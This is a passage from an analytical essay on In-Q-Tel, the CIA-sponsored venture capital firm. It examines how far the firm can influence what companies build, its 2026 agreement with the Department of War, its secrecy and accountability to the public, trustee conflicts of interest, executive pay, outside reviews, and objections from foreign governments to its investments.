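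IQT's deals have often been worth less than $3 million. A $3 million investment would have been between 2 and 3% of each of these rounds, and an equity-only investment of $500,000 would have been less than 0.5%. The $3 million would also have produced a ratio of at least 37 to 1 in all three rounds, even though the companies already had plenty of other investors.

RAND's model gives a rough idea of how little such a sum might do. Suppose the company in the example above has $100, with only $2 reserved for government prototypes. It would make an average of 26.5 government prototypes and 22.5 private ones, close to the even split it would have chosen anyway. Even this small shift assumes that IQT's whole contribution pays for rechannelling and none of it buys shares.

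These AI products also have large markets outside intelligence. Deepgram's software, for example, is useful to call centres as well as to agencies that intercept phone calls. IQT could get such a product into government use without changing it much.

Even a small In-Q-Tel investment can strongly influence what a company builds, as the meetings it arranged between Palantir and intelligence analysts showed. But an AI company worth billions of dollars can usually arrange such meetings itself.

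IQT may also be investing more in each company. Its move towards fewer, larger investments followed consultations with defence, intelligence and homeland security officials, so the agencies had a say in its new priorities. Bowsher told Axios that the government should move much of its spending from the traditional contractors to companies making "cheap, unmanned things". IQT will still be a small part of the market. Its public funding of around $100 million a year is about 1% of the value of the world's defence-technology deals in 2025, which Axios puts at nearly $9.5 billion.

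IQT's October 2026 agreement with the Department of War may matter more than the size of its investments. The agreement covers six areas: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed-energy weapons, and hypersonics. The department had already chosen these priorities, and in January it named the officials who would lead work on all six (War Department, 2026). IQT will recommend companies, and the department will find military sponsors for the technologies that pass its checks.

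The announcement in Newsroom America describes this mainly as a way to get finished commercial products to soldiers faster, which is the adoption claim. It also quotes Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary responsible, saying the department wants to become a "rapid customer" for companies outside the traditional defence industry. If AI companies believe that, some will design for the military before IQT has offered them anything. The U.S. Army's *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation* describes a similar partnership between an Army weapons-development centre in New Jersey, IQT and the CIA.

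The government also has much stronger ways to influence AI companies. It can buy from them directly, which the CIA is trying to do faster, and it can penalise them. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes a dispute that began when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)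 that the ruling still stood in mid-November. IQT has no comparable power. An AI company that dislikes the terms of a work program can decline and raise the money elsewhere.

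## Is In-Q-Tel accountable for the influence it has?

American taxpayers provide about $100 million a year to IQT and can't refuse, as a start-up that dislikes its terms can. The CIA and Congress can examine how IQT spends that money, but everyone else depends mainly on tax returns, leaks and journalists.

### Secrecy and independence

The Wall Street Journal's *CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016) reported that IQT had left more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments unannounced. Some of the names had leaked, including those in The Intercept's 2016 document. The Journal was able to identify 234 of the 300-odd companies, and the archive site The Memory Hole 2 has preserved the list. IQT never said how much it had invested in any of them. It has made more than 500 investments since.

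People familiar with the deals told the Journal that IQT sometimes keeps an investment quiet for national security and sometimes because the start-up doesn't want the publicity. A young company has an obvious reason to hide a link with the CIA, but its customers may have just as good a reason to want to know about it. Even the company's managers may not know much about the CIA's plans. Russ Lebovitz ran Skincential Sciences, a skincare firm with a painless way of removing the outer layer of skin that can also yield DNA. He told The Intercept in 2016 that IQT was interested in the DNA, but that he was unsure what the CIA intended to do with it.

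The undisclosed deals also leave a gap in the evidence about surveillance. IQT's public portfolio looks more innocent than the whole if those deals include the most sensitive work, but it may not if they mostly involve start-ups that find their connection to IQT embarrassing.

As a nonprofit, IQT has to publish its tax returns, whereas the CIA's accounts are classified. Sherwood News found that IQT's net assets grew from around $100 million in 2011 to $930 million at the end of 2023, and that it had received more than $1.2 billion in public money since 2011. Without government grants, IQT would have lost money in 12 of the past 13 years. These figures imply that IQT spent roughly $370 million more than its other income, and that it still holds assets worth most of what taxpayers gave it. That eases concerns about waste, but it is unclear why a firm with assets worth nine years of grants needs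 another $100 million a year.

Journalists have also traced individual deals. *The CIA's venture capital firm has been busy lately* (Dugan, 2021) discusses IQT money that went to the encrypted chat app Wickr. But readers can't learn from these accounts whether an agency ended up using what IQT paid for.

The Journal also reported that IQT "runs almost all investment decisions by" the CIA, although its officials regard the firm as independent. Earlier accounts say that IQT needs no approval from the agency. *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), an independent review of IQT by Business Executives for National Security, describes the procedure at the time. IQT's trustees, or their finance committee, had to approve any investment above $250,000. Staff from the Interface Center, the CIA's liaison office, observed the meetings where IQT's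 managers chose investments. IQT also had to notify the CIA of every share purchase so that the agency could ask questions or offer advice.

The two accounts are compatible, since people often consult somebody who has no veto. But the CIA also had financial influence over IQT. It provided nearly all of the firm's money under a contract that came up for renewal every year, and it had a say in bonuses. Each year the trustees consulted the CIA and gave the whole firm a score from one to five. A one meant no bonuses, and a five raised the pool to 150% of its target. The chief executive's target bonus was half of base salary. The CIA's input into the score still appears in the 2010 tax return, which Reinert quotes. Managers would have had good reason to listen to the agency even when they were free to ignore it.

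IQT therefore looks fairly accountable to the CIA but much less accountable to the public. Making it more independent would not fix this, because the CIA would have less control over public money and outsiders would see no more than they do now.

### Conflicts of interest

The Journal found that nearly half of IQT's trustees had a financial connection with a company IQT had funded. That is about five people, since the Journal mentions 12 trustees and Business Insider's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups* gives 11. IQT had made at least 17 investments, about 5% of its total, in businesses linked to a trustee. In three of those cases, the trustee sat on the company's board.

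Forterra Systems, a Californian virtual-reality company, looks like the worst case. Charles Boyd, a retired Air Force general, joined the boards of Forterra and IQT in 2006 and recommended that IQT invest. IQT invested the next year, though Boyd took no part in the decision. Forterra's products had little commercial appeal. It built some tools for the military and won government contracts, but closed in 2010, and its investors, including the publicly funded IQT, took heavy losses. Boyd's stock options paid nothing, and he said his only compensation was $5,000 as the company shut down.

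Anita Jones, an IQT trustee since 2002, was on the board of CyPhy Works, a Massachusetts drone maker. Another investor suggested approaching IQT, which invested in 2015. IQT said Jones stayed out of the discussions. IQT then proposed changes to a surveillance drone that stays up for hundreds of hours because a thin tether supplies its power. The government uses the resulting model, and other customers can buy it. This is better evidence that IQT steers companies than most of the famous cases, because CyPhy's chief executive, Helen Greiner, described IQT asking its government customers what "would be the most useful". However, CyPhy already made surveillance drones, so IQT changed the design without changing the company's line of business.

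More often, the link is through a trustee's employer. Peter Barris helped run New Enterprise Associates, a large venture firm that already owned part of the data-storage company Cleversafe when IQT invested in 2010. He later joined Cleversafe's board and was involved in restructuring the company before its sale for $1.3 billion. Barris had not recommended or voted on IQT's investment. He also said that, at least three times, IQT had turned down companies connected with his firm after he suggested them.

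IQT's rules allow trustees to recommend companies they have ties to, provided they disclose those ties to IQT and the CIA and take no part in the review or the vote. A policy from 2000 also bars trustees, staff and their families from investing their own money in a company IQT backs unless the board approves. Neither rule stops a trustee from gaining indirectly. A trustee who is a director with stock options, or a partner in a venture firm, can take no part in the vote and still benefit if IQT's money and reputation raise a company's value.

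Jeffrey Smith, IQT's outside lawyer, defended the arrangement by saying that "you want a board who knows what the hell they are doing". Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Columbia, agreed that people without commercial ties to the industry would not be much use. This is a good argument for having venture capitalists on the board, but it doesn't explain why the public should not see which trustees recused themselves from which deals, at least for investments IQT has already announced.

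Pay at IQT is also disputed. Its chief executive received $965,023 in 2010, according to Reinert, and about $1.96 million by 2012, according to a news report on TRANSCEND's website. When German brought up the current figure of $2 million, Sue Gordon replied that the head of Northrop Grumman, one of the biggest defence contractors, earns far more. That is a weak comparison for a nonprofit with fewer than 200 employees. Reinert makes a better one with successful Silicon Valley venture firms, where a managing partner might make $1 million to $5 million before bonuses. He was worried that IQT paid too little to attract good people.

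Chris Darby had outside ventures while he was IQT's chief executive, which makes it harder to defend a high salary as a way to keep executives from needing them. He chaired Endgame, a cybersecurity company, and recused himself when its competitors asked IQT for money. The Intercept (2022) reported on a more ambitious venture, Chain Bridge I, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which sells shares to the public and then looks for a private business to buy. Darby, IQT's president Steve Bowsher and the investor Michael Rolnick led the group behind it. Its board included a former deputy director of the CIA, and it was looking for a national security company "poised to benefit" from defence spending.

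William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called this "the revolving door on steroids". IQT answered that its trustees had approved Darby's role in advance as a private activity, with conditions to keep the two organisations separate. But they were harder to separate than that suggests. AIM13, an investment firm, says on its website that its relationship with IQT's leaders gave it the chance to invest alongside them. IQT's executives also hear what agencies need and what start-ups are building, which would help anyone choosing a defence company to buy. The Intercept did not report that they misused this knowledge.

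The venture went badly. The Messenger's *A CIA-Linked Investment Fund Is Falling Apart* (2023) reported that Chain Bridge had raised $230 million, missed its deadline for a deal and returned nearly $200 million to investors. Darby left IQT for Cerberus, a private investment firm, and Intelligence Community News reported that Bowsher took over as chief executive that December. The venture probably made nobody rich, but IQT's trustees had been willing to let its two most senior executives try to profit from it.

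### Who checks IQT's work?

House investigators, the CIA's inspector general and an accounting firm all examined IQT within two years of its founding. Congress also ordered an independent study of its costs and benefits, and the CIA chose Business Executives for National Security (BENS), a nonprofit association of business leaders, to conduct it. A panel of 30 executives and their staff conducted more than 100 interviews in the first half of 2001.

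The BENS panel concluded that the model made sense and that its potential advantage to the CIA outweighed the risk, although several members had started out sceptical and some came from firms that could regard IQT as a competitor. IQT had considered over 750 business plans, chosen 23 and brought three products to the pilot stage. One pilot replaced the binder of cuttings in presidential briefings with a searchable laptop, which the CIA used to brief George W. Bush before he took office. A CIA official testing a different product said it did in minutes what technicians had told him would take two or three days.

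Most of the panel's reservations were about the CIA. New software had to pass up to six boards and 136 steps before it could run on the classified network. Analysts learned more about IQT from the press than from their own agency, and some offices resented giving up part of their budgets to pay for it. IQT and the CIA had tried two sets of performance measures without agreeing on either. The panel advised IQT not to expand to other agencies until it had succeeded at the CIA, and asked for a full assessment when the first charter expired in July 2004. Until then the panel wanted only routine audits, and its chairman, Lawrence Meador, told Government Executive that four reviews in two years seemed "a bit excessive".

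This was a serious review, though the panel came from the same small professional circle as IQT. One member, Howard Cox of the venture firm Greylock, was an IQT trustee by 2016. More importantly, the panel was judging a two-year-old firm that had not yet made a significant profit on any investment.

Reinert wrote in 2013 that the CIA had renewed the charter without the 2004 assessment, and that no independent panel had fully assessed IQT since. IQT had also taken on other customers without waiting for the assessment, investing in Keyhole on behalf of the mapping agency in 2003. It is less certain whether there has been a full public review since 2013. RAND's 2014 study of incentives wasn't one, and the Journal mentioned none in its 2016 investigation. Congressional committees may have examined IQT in private, but that would not help outsiders judge it.

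IQT's own statistics show why an outside check would be useful. The BENS panel calculated that IQT had attracted $2.15 from others for every dollar it spent on certain kinds of investment and development. The CIA's director put the ratio at 9 to 1 in 2012, the Journal reported 15 to 1 in 2016, and IQT has since claimed about 40 to 1. Its deals may have changed that much, or the figures may measure different things. An auditor with access to the contracts could find out which, and also check how many products the agencies adopted.

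### Should the CIA sponsor an investor at all?

Reinert supports cooperation between the CIA and private researchers but thinks a CIA-sponsored venture capital firm is the wrong way to arrange it. He argues that venture capital is difficult and the agency is badly suited to it, that buying shares adds little, and that foreign investments could involve the government in other countries' disputes.

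Reinert's doubts about IQT's competence have held up less well than his other criticisms. He pointed out that IQT struggled to replace Gilman Louie, its first chief executive, and that Louie's successor lasted four months. But Darby then stayed in the job for 17 years. German reports that IQT has backed 32 companies in the NatSec 100, an annual index of fast-growing defence start-ups, far more than any other fund. That is partly because IQT specialises in the field and makes many small investments, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that IQT can't find promising companies. Reinert had better support for his criticism that the CIA had difficulty using what IQT found, which the BENS panel had documented, but he had no later evidence on whether this had improved.

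His case against buying shares is stronger. It draws on Andrew Mara's survey of 34 IQT companies, published through the National Defense University in 2011. More than half called the equity investment the least valuable part of dealing with IQT, and 59% said they would very likely have raised enough money without it. Some said IQT had insisted on buying shares they didn't want to sell. IQT replies that an owner hears about problems sooner. One of its directors said in 2004 that customers are often the last to know. IQT can also reinvest its gains. But a contract could require a company to report problems, so the gains are the better argument for owning shares.

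Reinert proposes that IQT stop buying shares, pay only for licences and development work, and remove the CIA's observer from its board. Ending the share purchases would remove some conflicts of interest and legal risks, but it would do very little for people who worry about steering, because IQT can also change a product through development contracts. Removing the observer could make matters worse, because the CIA would still be paying but would know less about what it was paying for. That would be unlikely to reassure foreign governments. Reinert's call for a new independent review would have much smaller drawbacks and would be useful whichever side is right.

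### Foreign governments' objections

Reinert's main example of an IQT investment causing trouble abroad is Initiate Systems, a data-management company from Chicago whose software Canadian hospitals used to track patients' records. After IQT invested in 2006, Ontario's government investigated whether the CIA could have got hold of the records. The Washington Post, which Reinert quotes, reported at the end of the inquiry that "Canadians can rest easy". Initiate still had to deal with a government inquiry because of suspicion about one investor.

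Reinert also describes a political row in South Korea in 2013, when the president-elect nominated Kim Jeong-hun, a former IQT director, as science minister. An opponent demanded an explanation, and a newspaper asked whose side Kim would take if Korean and American interests conflicted.

The European objections are closer to the Korean worry than to the Canadian one. Critics worry that Quantum Systems, an important Munich drone maker that sells to Ukraine and Germany, may come to depend on the United States. Nobody has accused IQT of reading the company's files. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, the European Parliament's defence committee chair, told O'Donnell and Rugamer that IQT is "not a purely financial investor" because its mandate is to secure the best technology for American intelligence. Germany's defence ministry said that shareholders should not interfere with a defence company's operations,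 technology or research.

Jennifer Nelson, who runs IQT's international work, called Germany a "strategic ally" and said that IQT invests there so that allied governments can evaluate and adopt new technology faster. This extends the adoption claim to allies, but it doesn't address Strack-Zimmermann's concern about what happens when the allies disagree. Such a disagreement is no longer a remote possibility, because President Trump has threatened to abandon NATO.

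IQT's introductions to the CIA and FBI helped Quantum get an early start in the United States. "There were routes that opened up," said Sven Kruck, Quantum's co-chief executive, who gave other investors some of the credit. But the American government requires foreign defence suppliers to set up local operations, which is why Quantum has factories and staff in the United States. Quantum also can't sell technology it develops there to other countries without American approval.

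Those rules give Washington more control over Quantum than IQT's shares do, and they would apply no matter who had made the introductions. An inquiry like Ontario's could establish whether an investor had seen confidential data, but it could not remove this kind of dependence. Kruck said Quantum was stronger in the United States early on because "the German customer was much weaker". His account suggests that European governments could take a more practical first step towards reducing such companies' dependence on Washington by buying from them earlier.
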